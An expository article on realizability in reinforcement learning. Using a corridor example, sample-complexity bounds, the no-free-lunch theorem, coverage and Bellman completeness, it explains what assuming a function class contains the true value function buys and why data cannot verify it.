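# Realizability assumptions in learning value functions: what they buy, and why data alone cannot verify them

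## Value functions and the assumption that a class contains the right one

Realizability is the assumption that the function a learner is trying to estimate is among the functions it may choose from. A method that fits straight lines meets this assumption only when the true relationship is a straight line. The assumption appears throughout learning theory, but it is especially important in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes a sequence of actions and tries to collect as much total reward as it can. The function to estimate there is a value function, which gives, for each situation, the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. There are usually far too many situations to visit each one, so the learner has to infer most of their values from the few it has met. It does this using a set of candidate functions that somebody chose before any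 data came in. The claim that this set contains the right function is therefore an assumption about the world that was made without looking at the sample.

### States, policies and values

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a rule for the reward that comes with the step, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives an action, or the probabilities with which the agent draws one. A running policy produces a sequence of rewards r0, r1, r2 and so on, and the discounted return is the sum

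r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds 0.9^10, or about 0.35, to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Value functions are averages of this return. In the standard notation, which *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) also uses, V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. There is always a policy that does at least as well as every other from every state, and V* and Q* are its value functions. Learners often try to learn Q* because an agent that has it can act well without knowing how the environment works, by choosing the action with the largest Q* value in each state.

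The function Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q*(s, a) = the expected value of [ r + γ · (the largest Q*(s′, a′) over all actions a′) ],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. For any other candidate function f, the right-hand side with f in place of Q* gives the one-step Bellman update of f, and the gap between f and its update is the Bellman error of f. Only Q* has a Bellman error of zero everywhere. A single policy π has an equation of the same form for Q^π, with the action that π chooses in place of the best one.

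In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor whose cells are numbered by their distance from the exit, starting at 0. The corridor is long enough that its far end can be ignored. In each cell the agent can step towards the exit or away from it. Stepping out from cell 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to walk straight to the exit, which from cell k gives k rewards of 0 and then a 1, so V*(k) = 0.9^k. A step towards the exit from cell k has this same value, while a step away has value 0.9^(k+2), because the agent spends one extra step moving away and another coming back. The Bellman equation can be checked by hand. For cell 3 it gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.9^3.

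### What the learner sees

The learner does not know the rules of the environment. Its data are tuples (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the corridor, one tuple might be (3, towards, 0, 2), which does not include the value 0.729. If the data contain whole walks, the learner can add up the discounted rewards along each one to get its return. The corridor is deterministic, so a walk to the exit from cell 2 gives a return of exactly 0.81. In most environments, returns vary randomly around the value. A learner that has only separate tuples cannot compute returns, so it has to use the Bellman equation.

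It also matters how the tuples are collected. An online learner tries a policy in the environment, observes what happens and tries another. An offline learner, also called a batch learner, must learn from a fixed dataset that some other policy produced. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate the offline setting with clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment. Good simulators of people are hard to build, and an agent that experiments on real patients can do harm while it still knows little. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes two kinds of offline data. The data are either state-action pairs drawn independently from a fixed distribution or full trajectories of a policy that somebody ran.

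*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis, lists several arrangements between the two extremes, including a generative model and a local simulator. A generative model returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action the learner asks about. A local simulator lets the learner go back to any state it has already visited. Both let the learner try the same action twice in exactly the same state, which a hospital's records do not allow. Realizability is the same assumption in all these settings, but the means of checking it differ.

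### The function class

The function class F is the set of candidate value functions from which the learner picks, and the modeller fixes it before seeing the data. It might be all weighted sums of d chosen features of the state and action, with one free weight per feature, or all the functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute as its weights vary. Chen and Jiang describe it as where prior knowledge enters. Realizability means that Q* is in F. In the corridor, where V* is simpler to work with, it means that V* is in F. According to Li, the whole line of theory that uses function classes to model value functions or the environment's dynamics depends on some version of realizability. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) warns that guarantees proved for linear functions of known features can give misleading confidence when applied to arbitrary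 features from a deep network, because such features violate the assumption.

Adding functions to F can never make the assumption false, as Chen and Jiang point out. If F contains every function, the assumption is guaranteed to be true. But it is useful only when F excludes some functions. A class of all functions includes one for every possible set of values at the unvisited cells, so the learner could infer nothing about cell 20 from the returns from cells 0, 1 and 2.

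Suppose the learner observes returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from cells 0, 1 and 2. A modeller who knows nothing about the corridor might choose straight lines, a + b·k, as the class. The least-squares line, 0.9983 − 0.095k, passes within about 0.003 of all three observations. A modeller who knows that a fixed reward lies at the end of the walk, and that each step discounts it by a factor of 0.9, might choose the functions c × 0.9^k, with c free. This class contains the true value function, at c = 1, and the learner can find c by dividing a single noise-free return from any cell k by 0.9^k.

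| Distance k | True value 0.9^k | Fitted line | Line minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.808 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.523 | −0.067 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.048 | −0.300 |
| 20 | 0.122 | −0.902 | −1.023 |

At cell 20 the line predicts about −0.90, but the true value is about 0.12. A negative value is impossible here because no reward in the corridor is negative. Both modellers had the same three numbers, but the second also assumed the shape 0.9^k, which did not come from the data.

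### When the class is only nearly right

Few people who use a function class believe that it contains Q* exactly, so the theory has an approximate version. The misspecification error is the distance from the true value function to the nearest member of the class, and it is zero under realizability. Papers measure this distance in different ways. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) uses the squared difference from Q*, averaged over states and actions weighted by how often they occur in the data. If two states worth 1 and 0 turn up equally often, and the only function in the class assigns 0.5 to both, the error is 0.25. Chen and Jiang also average over the data, but they use the squared Bellman error of the best candidate instead of its distance to Q*. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026),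 which studies learners penalized for straying from a reference policy, uses a much stricter measure. It defines the error as the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the class and the Bellman updates that arise during learning.

Depending on the measure, the class of straight lines in the corridor example is either almost perfect or poor. Averaged over cells 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from the best line to the truth is about 0.000006, a typical gap of 0.002. If the measure is instead the largest gap anywhere from cell 0 to cell 20, the best line is 0.891 − 0.0439k, and it misses by 0.11. The line that the learner actually fitted misses by 1.02 by that measure, because nothing in the three observations favored the better line.

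### Right about which function

The version of realizability above concerns only Q*, but the assumption can also cover other value functions. Che states a stronger version, in which F contains the value function Q^π of every policy π. This is a natural assumption when an algorithm must evaluate many policies while searching for a good one, and it implies the version for Q* because the best policy is one of them. Jiang and Xie begin with the simpler task of using data from one policy to estimate how well another given policy would do. For this they require only that F contain Q^π for the policy being evaluated.

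Even in the corridor, a class can satisfy one of these versions and not another. The functions c × 0.9^k include V*, but they do not include the value function of a policy that walks to the exit from cells 0 to 10 and away from it everywhere beyond. That value function is 0.9^k up to cell 10 and 0 from cell 11 on, and no choice of c gives that. Straight lines do not include V*, but they do include the value function of the policy that always walks away, which is zero everywhere. A claim that a class is realizable is therefore incomplete unless the function is specified.

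Realizability can also be an assumption about policies. Li calls a class of policies realizable if it contains a best one. This is a weaker assumption than realizability for value functions. Any class of value functions gives a class of policies, each choosing the action with the largest value in every state. If the value functions include Q*, the policies include a best one, but the policies can include a best one even when the value functions don't include Q*. For example, the fitted line falls as k grows, so an agent that follows it correctly walks towards the exit, even though the estimate at cell 20 is off by about 1. That error would matter if the agent in cell 20 could instead take 0.05 and stop. It should refuse, because the walk is worth 0.12, but it would accept, because the line values the walk at −0.90. Later in the thesis, Li drops the assumption and studies agnostic guarantees,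 which ensure a result nearly as good as the best member of the class, even if that member is poor.

### Fitting, containing and finding

A function class can fit the data without containing the true value function, and even if the class does contain it, the learner may not find it.

A function can fit any amount of data perfectly and still be wrong about states the data doesn't cover. If all the recorded walks start in cells 0 and 1, the line 1 − 0.1k reproduces every return exactly, however many walks there are, but it puts the value of cell 20 at −1. Diochnos (2026) makes the same point about classifiers in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. By one common definition, a problem is realizable when some function in the class makes no errors under the distribution that generates the data. He notes that such a function may still disagree with the truth on inputs that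 this distribution never produces. He adopts a stronger definition, which requires the class to contain every function that could be the true one. A learner that must work for any distribution needs this stronger condition, because a distribution could put all its weight on a single input where the function in the class differs from the true one.

Noise-free data can show that a class does not contain the true value function, because any class that contains it has a member that fits such data perfectly. The three returns from cells 0, 1 and 2 rule out straight lines by a margin of 0.003 if they are known to be exact, but not if each return could be off by 0.01.

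A learner may also fail to find the true value function even when its class contains it. Suppose the learner has the right class for the corridor, c × 0.9^k, but its data are individual tuples instead of returns, all of them steps towards the exit from cell 1 or beyond. Every tuple has a reward of 0, and the Bellman equation for the walk to the exit requires only that the value at k be 0.9 times the value at k − 1. Any c satisfies this, so even a million such tuples would not distinguish c = 1 from c = 7. The data lack coverage, meaning that they leave out a state and action that the policy in question reaches, in this case the only step that earns a reward.

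Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted-Q evaluation, a basic algorithm for estimating Q^π, can diverge even when the data are unlimited, each least-squares problem is solved exactly, and F is a linear class with one free parameter that contains Q^π. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary member of F. For each tuple, it computes a target equal to the reward plus γ times the current estimate at the next state. It then finds the member of F that best fits these targets by least squares and repeats the procedure with this new estimate. The estimates can diverge because each round fits the Bellman update of the previous estimate, which can lie outside F even though Q^π is in F. Analyses of the algorithm therefore usually also assume Bellman completeness, the stronger condition that F contains the Bellman update of every one of its members.

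## What the assumption makes possible with finite data

A learner that has seen only some of the states still needs estimates for the rest, and in the corridor those estimates depended on the class the modeller chose. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this dependence by showing that no method that learns from data alone can succeed on every task that some method can solve. If the learner can assume that a given class contains the true function, a finite sample is enough, and the sample size needed does not depend on the number of states.

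### No learner succeeds on every task

The theorem concerns binary classification, in which every input has a label of 0 or 1 that the learner predicts. Learning a value function is a case of this when each state offers a single action, which ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 1. The label of a state is then its value.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learners that receive m labeled examples, drawn independently from some distribution, when there are more than 2m possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a distribution and a noise-free true labeling on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner mislabels at least 1/8 of new draws. Some other learner predicts all of these labels correctly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state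 the modern form more generally, as the claim that for every learner there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well.

The proof averages the learner's error over all possible labelings of 2m inputs, each drawn with equal probability. There are 2^(2m) labelings, and any of them could be the truth. The sample contains at most m different inputs, so at least m remain unseen. For any unseen input v, the labelings can be sorted into pairs that agree everywhere except at v. Both labelings in a pair produce the same sample, so the learner makes the same prediction for v under both, and this prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. The learner is therefore wrong about v under exactly half of the labelings. Since at least half of the inputs are unseen, the learner's average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

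The average is at least 1/4 whichever inputs the sample contains. Some labeling must then give an expected error of at least 1/4, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. For that labeling, let p be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error never exceeds 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected value is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. A learner that ignores the data and always outputs this labeling makes no mistakes on the task.

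Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example in which bowls of oatmeal differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds has four possible labelings left for the other two. Any prediction is right about both under one labeling, wrong about both under another, and right about exactly one under the remaining two. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, shortens the general proof by drawing the true labeling at random, which makes the label of an unseen input a coin flip independent of the sample. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, writes the textbook proof in a form that a computer can check.

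If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, the same argument gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which grows with k. With a hundred inputs for every example, the expected error is at least 0.495, hardly better than guessing.

The proof requires every labeling to be possible. If a function class excludes one labeling from a pair, the labels in the sample may determine the label of v, and the pairing argument fails. In the theorem, a learner is a fixed rule whose only input is data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a function class as a second input. Such a method is a different learner for each class, and by the theorem each of these learners has its own bad task.

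It does not follow that all learners are equally good. David Wolpert drew that conclusion in the 1990s from an earlier version of the theorem, which averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight and so gave every learner an expected error of 1/2 on unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing supports the equal weights. They cite Rao and colleagues, who argued in 1995 that such weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible, since the labels seen so far carry no information about new ones. The modern version uses no weights, and it allows one learner to be strictly better than another. According to results by Belot, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite, there are some sequence-prediction problems in which, for every learner, another learner succeeds in all the same cases and in others too. The bad task may also be a patternless labeling that never comes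 up in practice, though what could justify ruling it out is a separate question.

### Eliminating wrong candidates

Suppose the modeller has chosen a finite class F that contains the true function, and the labels still have no noise. The examples are independent draws from a distribution D, and a candidate's error is the probability that it is wrong on a new draw from D. The learner picks any candidate that fits all n examples. Realizability guarantees that one exists, because the true function always fits. The learner can fail only by picking a candidate that fits the sample but has an error above ε.

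A candidate with an error above ε is right on a single draw with probability less than 1 − ε. It is right on all n draws with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |F| such candidates, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of these bad candidates fits the whole sample is therefore at most |F| · e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

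n ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 3.0, and n is about 1,700. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of draws has about a 1 in 22 million chance of making no mistakes on that many examples. Even if nearly all the candidates were this bad, the chance that at least one of them made no mistakes would be below 5%.

The number of states does not appear in the formula because the learner can eliminate candidates without visiting every state. A single example eliminates every candidate that is wrong at that state, whatever they predict elsewhere. A million candidates therefore require the same 1,700 examples whether there are a thousand states or 10^100.

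If the class is unrestricted, the bound again depends on the number of states. The class of all labelings of N states has 2^N members, so ln|F| is N · ln 2, and for a million states the bound rises to about 69 million examples. A better proof could lower that figure, but not below half a million, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any learner with fewer than N/2 examples.

The limit of 1% applies only to new draws from D, not to states that D hardly ever produces.

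### When every candidate makes mistakes

If F does not contain the true function, the learner can no longer discard a candidate after one mistake, since the best member of the class may make mistakes too. It has to estimate how often each candidate is wrong and pick the one with the fewest mistakes in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single candidate, the probability that the error rate in the sample is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding this up over the class and requiring a total of at most δ gives

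n ≥ 2 · (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

If every candidate's estimated error is within ε/2 of its true error, the chosen candidate's error exceeds the best candidate's by at most ε. This is because the estimates can understate the chosen candidate's error by up to ε/2 and overstate the best candidate's by up to ε/2. With the same numbers as before, the bound gives about 350,000 examples, roughly 200 times as many as under realizability.

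Most of the difference comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. For example, it takes about 300 flips to distinguish a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of error, because a single head rules out the first coin. Distinguishing a 30% chance of heads from a 31% chance takes about 23,000 flips at the same reliability.

The agnostic guarantee is also weaker, even though it requires a larger sample. Under realizability, the learner finds a candidate that is wrong on at most 1% of draws. The agnostic guarantee only ensures that the error rate of the learner's choice is within one percentage point of the best member's, so if the best member is wrong on 30% of draws, the learner's choice may be wrong on 31%.

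### The cost of a larger class

A modeller who doubts that F contains the truth can make realizability more plausible by adding candidates. At first this requires few extra examples, because both bounds depend on the size of the class only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.01, doubling the class adds 69 examples to the bound for realizable classes. A modeller who cannot decide between ten classes of a million candidates each can merge them, which adds about 230 examples to the bound for a single class.

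| Class | Examples if realizable | Examples otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 candidates | 1,700 | 350,000 |
| 10^12 candidates | 3,100 | 630,000 |
| 10 weights of 64 bits each | 45,000 | 8.9 million |
| All labelings of a million states | 69 million | 14 billion |
| A million weights of 64 bits each | 4.4 billion | 890 billion |

All the figures are for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For the classes with weights, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the fact that a computer stores each real number in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits per number, a class with d adjustable weights has at most 2^(64d) members, and each further weight adds about 4,400 examples to the bound under realizability. Hedging by adding a few candidates therefore requires far fewer extra examples than hedging by adding many free parameters.

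A bound based on the number of functions in a class can greatly overstate how many examples are needed. In the textbook's example of thresholds on a line, each function gives the label 1 to all numbers below some cutoff. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but under realizability 369 examples are enough for the same ε and δ. The theory of infinite classes replaces ln|F| with measures such as the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. Similarly, in the corridor, if the modeller is unsure of the factor 0.9 and allows any positive factor β, the class grows from c × 0.9^k to c × β^k, yet two noise-free returns from different cells determine both c and β.

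Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best member of the class, and the estimation error is the additional error from choosing a member using a finite sample. Adding members to the class raises the bound on the estimation error. Under realizability the approximation error is zero, so the modeller only has to keep the class small enough for the sample. With 10,000 noise-free examples and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a class of up to about 10^42 members. A model with two 64-bit weights stays within that limit, but one with three can exceed it.

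### From a fitted function to a decision

An error in a fitted function matters only to the extent that it leads the agent to choose bad actions. Jiang works out how function error relates to action quality in the contextual bandit, where each episode consists of one state, one action and one reward. Q*(s, a) is therefore the expected reward.

The data in this setting come from a policy that tries every action in every state with probability at least 1/C, and the learner fits the rewards by least squares. Let ε now stand for the amount by which the expected squared error of the fitted function exceeds that of the best member of F. Jiang's theorem is that, if Q* is in F, an agent that always takes the action with the highest fitted value loses on average at most

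2√(Cε)

compared with the best policy.

The proof uses realizability at the start. Q* is the best possible predictor of a noisy reward, so if it is in F, then ε is exactly the average squared distance between the fitted function f and Q* on the data. In a given state, let a* be the best action and a the action the agent takes. The agent takes a because f assigns it at least as high a value as a*. It can therefore lose reward only if f underestimates a* or overestimates a, and the loss is at most the sum of these two errors. The data contain each action at least a fraction 1/C of the time, so the mean square of each error over states is at most Cε. The mean size of an error is at most the square root of its mean square, so it is at most √(Cε) for each error.

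If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data contain two actions equally often, then C = 2, and an ε of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.028. With ten equally frequent actions, the limit is 0.063. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value halves the limit.

Noisy rewards also change the number of examples needed. Even Q* misses individual rewards, so the elimination argument no longer works, but realizability still helps. On each example, we can subtract the squared error of Q* from that of a candidate. If rewards and candidates lie between 0 and 1, the average of this difference is the candidate's mean squared distance from Q*, and its variance is at most four times that average. The comparison therefore has little noise when the candidate is close to Q*. Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account, then gives a bound of about 9.3 · (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε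 examples. For a million candidates and ε = 0.01, this is about 16,000 examples, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 350,000. If Q* is not in the class, two candidates can have the same average error and still differ widely from each other, so the variance of the difference in their squared errors need not be small.

Even 16,000 examples give only a loose guarantee on reward. With two actions, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.28, and reducing this bound to 0.028 takes about 1.6 million examples. Jiang also gives a version of the theorem without realizability, which adds the misspecification error to ε under the square root. If that error is 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.28, no matter how many examples there are.

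### Many steps without a class of value functions

In classification, a class that is learnable under realizability is also learnable without it, although the learner needs more examples. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, count this equivalence among the best-known results of learning theory. When rewards depend on many steps, lacking a suitable class of value functions can harm a learner far more.

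A two-step problem is enough to show the difficulty in off-policy evaluation, where the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Suppose the second step has 10^12 states, of which a random half give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The data come in two separate lists. The first has 100,000 tuples from the first step, each with the action the evaluated policy would take, a reward of 0, and the next state. The second has 100,000 tuples from the second step, each with a state drawn uniformly at random and its reward. Without discounting, the policy's value is the probability that its first step leads to a state with reward 1. That value could be 1 if the first step always leads to such states, or 0 if it never does. Without further assumptions, the learner can tell these cases apart only if some state appears in both lists, and the expected number of matches is 0.01.

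Suppose the learner also has a class of a million candidates that includes the true reward function. About 1,700 tuples from the second list are enough to find a candidate that is wrong on at most 1% of the states. The learner can apply this candidate to the next states in the first list. If those next states are spread evenly over half of all states, the candidate is wrong on at most 2% of them, so the estimate of the policy's value is off by at most 0.02, apart from sampling error.

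Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in general terms. In a large state space, almost every state appears in the data at most once, so the learner relies on the class to distinguish states from one another. If every candidate gives two states the same values, the learner can do no better than treat them as one state, an idea that Xie and Jiang's tournament algorithm BVFT also uses. Jia and colleagues also prove that, even when the class is realizable and the data cover the policy well, off-policy evaluation can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

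In agnostic reinforcement learning, which Li studies, the learner does without value functions and searches a class of policies for its best member. In classification, a learner can test every candidate on the same labeled example, but a run in an environment can test only the policies that would have taken the same actions. With two actions and 50 steps there are 2^50, or about 10^15, action sequences, so a run with random actions agrees with a given policy about once in 10^15 tries. The learner can instead run each policy separately, but then the number of runs grows with the number of policies rather than with its logarithm. For a million policies with returns between 0 and 1, coming within 0.01 of the best takes 350,000 runs of each policy by Hoeffding's inequality, or 3.5 × 10^11 runs in total.

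A 50-step lock shows how much a class of value functions can contribute. At each step, one of two buttons is correct and the other jams the lock permanently. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it completes a run without a mistake. After each press, it sees an image that has never appeared before. Images of a jammed lock differ from the others, but the agent does not know how. If it searches through the button sequences, it learns nothing until the end of each run and has to try, on average, about half of the 10^15 sequences.

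Now suppose the agent has a class of value functions with one candidate for each button sequence. Every candidate assigns 0 to images of a jammed lock and 1 to all other images, and the candidates differ only in which button they assign 1 at each step. This class also has 2^50 members, but the agent can now detect a mistake immediately. If a candidate assigns 1 to the wrong button, it assigns 0 to the next image, which violates the Bellman equation. Each failed run therefore reveals the correct button for one more step, and the agent opens the lock within 51 runs.

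Li proves a general result of this kind using coverability, a property of the environment and the policy class. Coverability is good when a single distribution over states and actions can cover every policy in the class. The lock has good coverability because an even mixture of jammed and working locks with both buttons covers every policy to within a factor of 4. Li shows that, for any number of steps, some problems with equally good coverability require exponentially many samples for every agnostic policy learner, even one that can reset the environment. Methods based on value functions can take advantage of good coverability.

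Some policy classes can be learned without exponentially many samples. Li shows that, for a learner with a generative model, the worst-case number of samples depends on the spanning capacity, a complexity measure determined by the policy class alone. If the spanning capacity is small, such a learner can learn the class in every environment. A small spanning capacity is not enough for an online learner, so Li adds a condition on the structure of the class.

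Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a condition that links the class to the environment. The class does not have to contain an optimal policy, but it must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and it must satisfy variational gradient dominance. Under this second condition, the gap in performance between any policy in the class and the best one is at most ν times the improvement that the gradient predicts for the most promising move within the class, plus a small allowance. A policy that is far from the best therefore always has a noticeable direction of improvement. When both conditions hold, the number of samples depends on the logarithm of the class's covering number, which is the number of policies needed to approximate all the others, not on the number of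 states.

This helps only if ν is not too large. An agent that presses the lock's buttons at random succeeds with probability 2^(−50), and according to the gradient, a move towards the correct buttons would improve this by only 50 times that amount. The lock therefore satisfies the condition only if ν is at least about 2 × 10^13. One of Sherman and colleagues' error bounds contains the term ν²/K after K updates, so it is useless for the lock. However, they estimated ν in several standard environments and found reasonable values.

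## What else is needed to learn a value function

In ordinary regression, a learner needs only a class that contains the true function and enough data. The same holds for value functions if the learner observes returns from the policy being evaluated, since each return is a noisy observation of the value. A learner with separate tuples, or with data from a different policy, has no such observations. It has to compute its regression targets from its current estimate, which requires stronger conditions on both the class and the data.

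### Fitting targets that depend on the current estimate

Fitted Q-Iteration is the version of fitted-Q evaluation that estimates Q*. It uses the same repeated least-squares fits, but the target for a tuple (s, a, r, s′) is r plus γ times the largest current estimate at s′, instead of the estimate for the action a given policy would take. Chen and Jiang describe DQN, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q*, as an approximation of this procedure when it runs on data from other policies.

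Suppose the only action in the corridor is a step towards the exit, so that each cell has a single value. The class is c × 0.9^k, which contains the true value function at c = 1, and the data contain cells 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The learner starts from c = 0, so its estimate is 0 everywhere. In the first round, the target for cell 0 is the reward of 1, because the episode ends there, and the targets for cells 1 and 2 are 0.9 × 0 = 0. No function in the class matches all three targets. The least-squares fit is c = 0.405, which gives estimates of 0.405, 0.365 and 0.328. In the second round, the targets are 1, 0.365 and 0.328, and the fit is c = 0.647.

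The true value function is in the class, but the targets lie outside it in every round. Here this only slows learning. Each round removes about 41% of the remaining error in c, and after ten rounds c is 0.994. A single fit to the returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 would have given c = 1.

Two states are enough to reproduce the divergence that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The class assigns w to A and 2w to B, with w free, so it contains the true value function at w = 0. The data contain both states equally often, and γ is 0.9. If the learner starts from w = 1, its estimates are 1 and 2. Both states lead to B, so both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best fit is w = 1.08, which gives estimates of 1.08 and 2.16. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 2,200 after 100 rounds. More data would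 not help, because the transitions are deterministic and the existing data give every target exactly.

The Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so on its own it would have reduced that error from 2 to 1.8. The least-squares fit then raised the estimate at B to 2.16, above both targets, because no function in the class gives A and B the same nonzero value.

### Coverage

The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. For a given policy and step, let ν(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of the same pair in the data. The coefficient C is the smallest number such that

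ν(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a)

for every policy, every step and every pair. If some policy is certain to reach a pair that makes up 2% of the data, C is at least 50. If the data never include a pair that some policy can reach, as in the corridor data without cell 0, C is infinite. The coefficient limits how much worse a fitted function can be where a policy goes than where the data are. An average squared error of ε on the data is at most Cε under any policy.

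This definition requires the data to cover states and actions, which is much easier than covering whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie compare it with importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by giving more weight to recorded trajectories that the policy would have been more likely to produce. Importance sampling needs no function class, but the number of trajectories it requires can grow exponentially with their length. By contrast, in an environment with one state and two actions, C = 2 for data collected with random actions, whatever the trajectory length.

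Whether C can be small also depends on the environment. Chen and Jiang prove this with a tree in which the agent chooses between branches at each of H steps. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one where the probability is slightly higher. With two branches at each step there are 2^H leaves, and for each leaf some policy is certain to reach it. At least one leaf makes up no more than 1/2^H of the data, so C is at least 2^H for any dataset. Finding the better leaf takes exponentially many samples even with suitable function classes. In other environments C stays small although there are far too many states to list. If an agent moves through a grid of 100 cells with four actions and sees a different image each time, a suitable mixture of policies produces data with C of at most 400.

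### Bellman completeness

Bellman completeness, the condition that F contains the update of each of its members, solves the problem of targets outside the class. Given a state and action, the expected value of the target is the Bellman update of the current estimate, so under completeness every round of Fitted Q-Iteration is an ordinary regression whose true function is in F. Each round adds a small error, and the errors from earlier rounds shrink by a factor of γ each time. Chen and Jiang show that, up to a constant,

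C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − γ)^4)

tuples are enough to make the loss at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return. The number of states does not appear. The horizon matters a great deal, however, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

A finite class that is complete is also realizable. Repeatedly applying the Bellman update to any member produces only functions in the class, and each update multiplies the largest gap between the function and Q* by at most γ. A finite class allows only finitely many different gaps, so the gap must eventually reach zero.

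A realizable class need not be complete. Suppose the corridor has only cells 0 to 20, and the class contains only V*. This class is complete, because V* is its own update. If we add the function that is 0 everywhere, the class is still realizable, because it contains V*, but it is no longer complete. The update of the zero function is 1 at cell 0 and 0 elsewhere, and the class does not contain that function. Adding that function is not enough, because its own update is 1 at cell 0, 0.9 at cell 1 and 0 beyond. Each update corrects one more cell, so the modeller must add 20 functions in total to make the class complete again.

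Adding candidate functions is an easy way to make realizability more plausible. However, Li points out that even one extra function can break completeness, although one would not expect the larger class to be much harder to learn with. Similarly, a larger neural network may be able to represent every function that a smaller one can, but this does not make its class complete.

Completeness is a much stronger condition than realizability for classes that divide the states into groups and give each group one value per action. Such a class is realizable if the states in each group have the same Q* values. Chen and Jiang show that it is complete only if the grouping is a bisimulation, which means that the states in a group also give the same rewards and lead to each group with the same probabilities. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode has the same value as one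 that gives no reward and leads to a final reward of 1. A realizable class can put these two states in one group, but it would not be complete because their rewards differ.

If a modeller has a class of models of the environment instead of a class of value functions, and one of the models is correct, completeness needs no separate assumption. The learner can compute the best value function under each model, and then the update of each of these functions under every model. Chen and Jiang's algorithm for this case keeps the updates in a second class, so the class of best value functions does not have to contain them. If there are N models, the second class has at most N² members, and the logarithm of its size is at most twice log N. Realizability of the models is therefore enough, given good coverage. It is a strong assumption, because a correct model gives the reward and the probability of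 every next state, while Q* summarizes all of this in one number for each state and action.

### The conjecture that realizability and coverage are not enough

The divergence in the two-state example shows only that one algorithm can fail. The transitions there are deterministic, so the data determine the Bellman error exactly, and an algorithm that minimized it would find w = 0. When next states are random, the Bellman error is much harder to estimate from tuples.

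In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a small C are not enough for any algorithm based on value functions, meaning one whose only information about a state is the values the candidates assign to it. According to the conjecture, the number of samples such an algorithm needs cannot be bounded by a polynomial in C, ln|F|, the horizon and the required accuracy.

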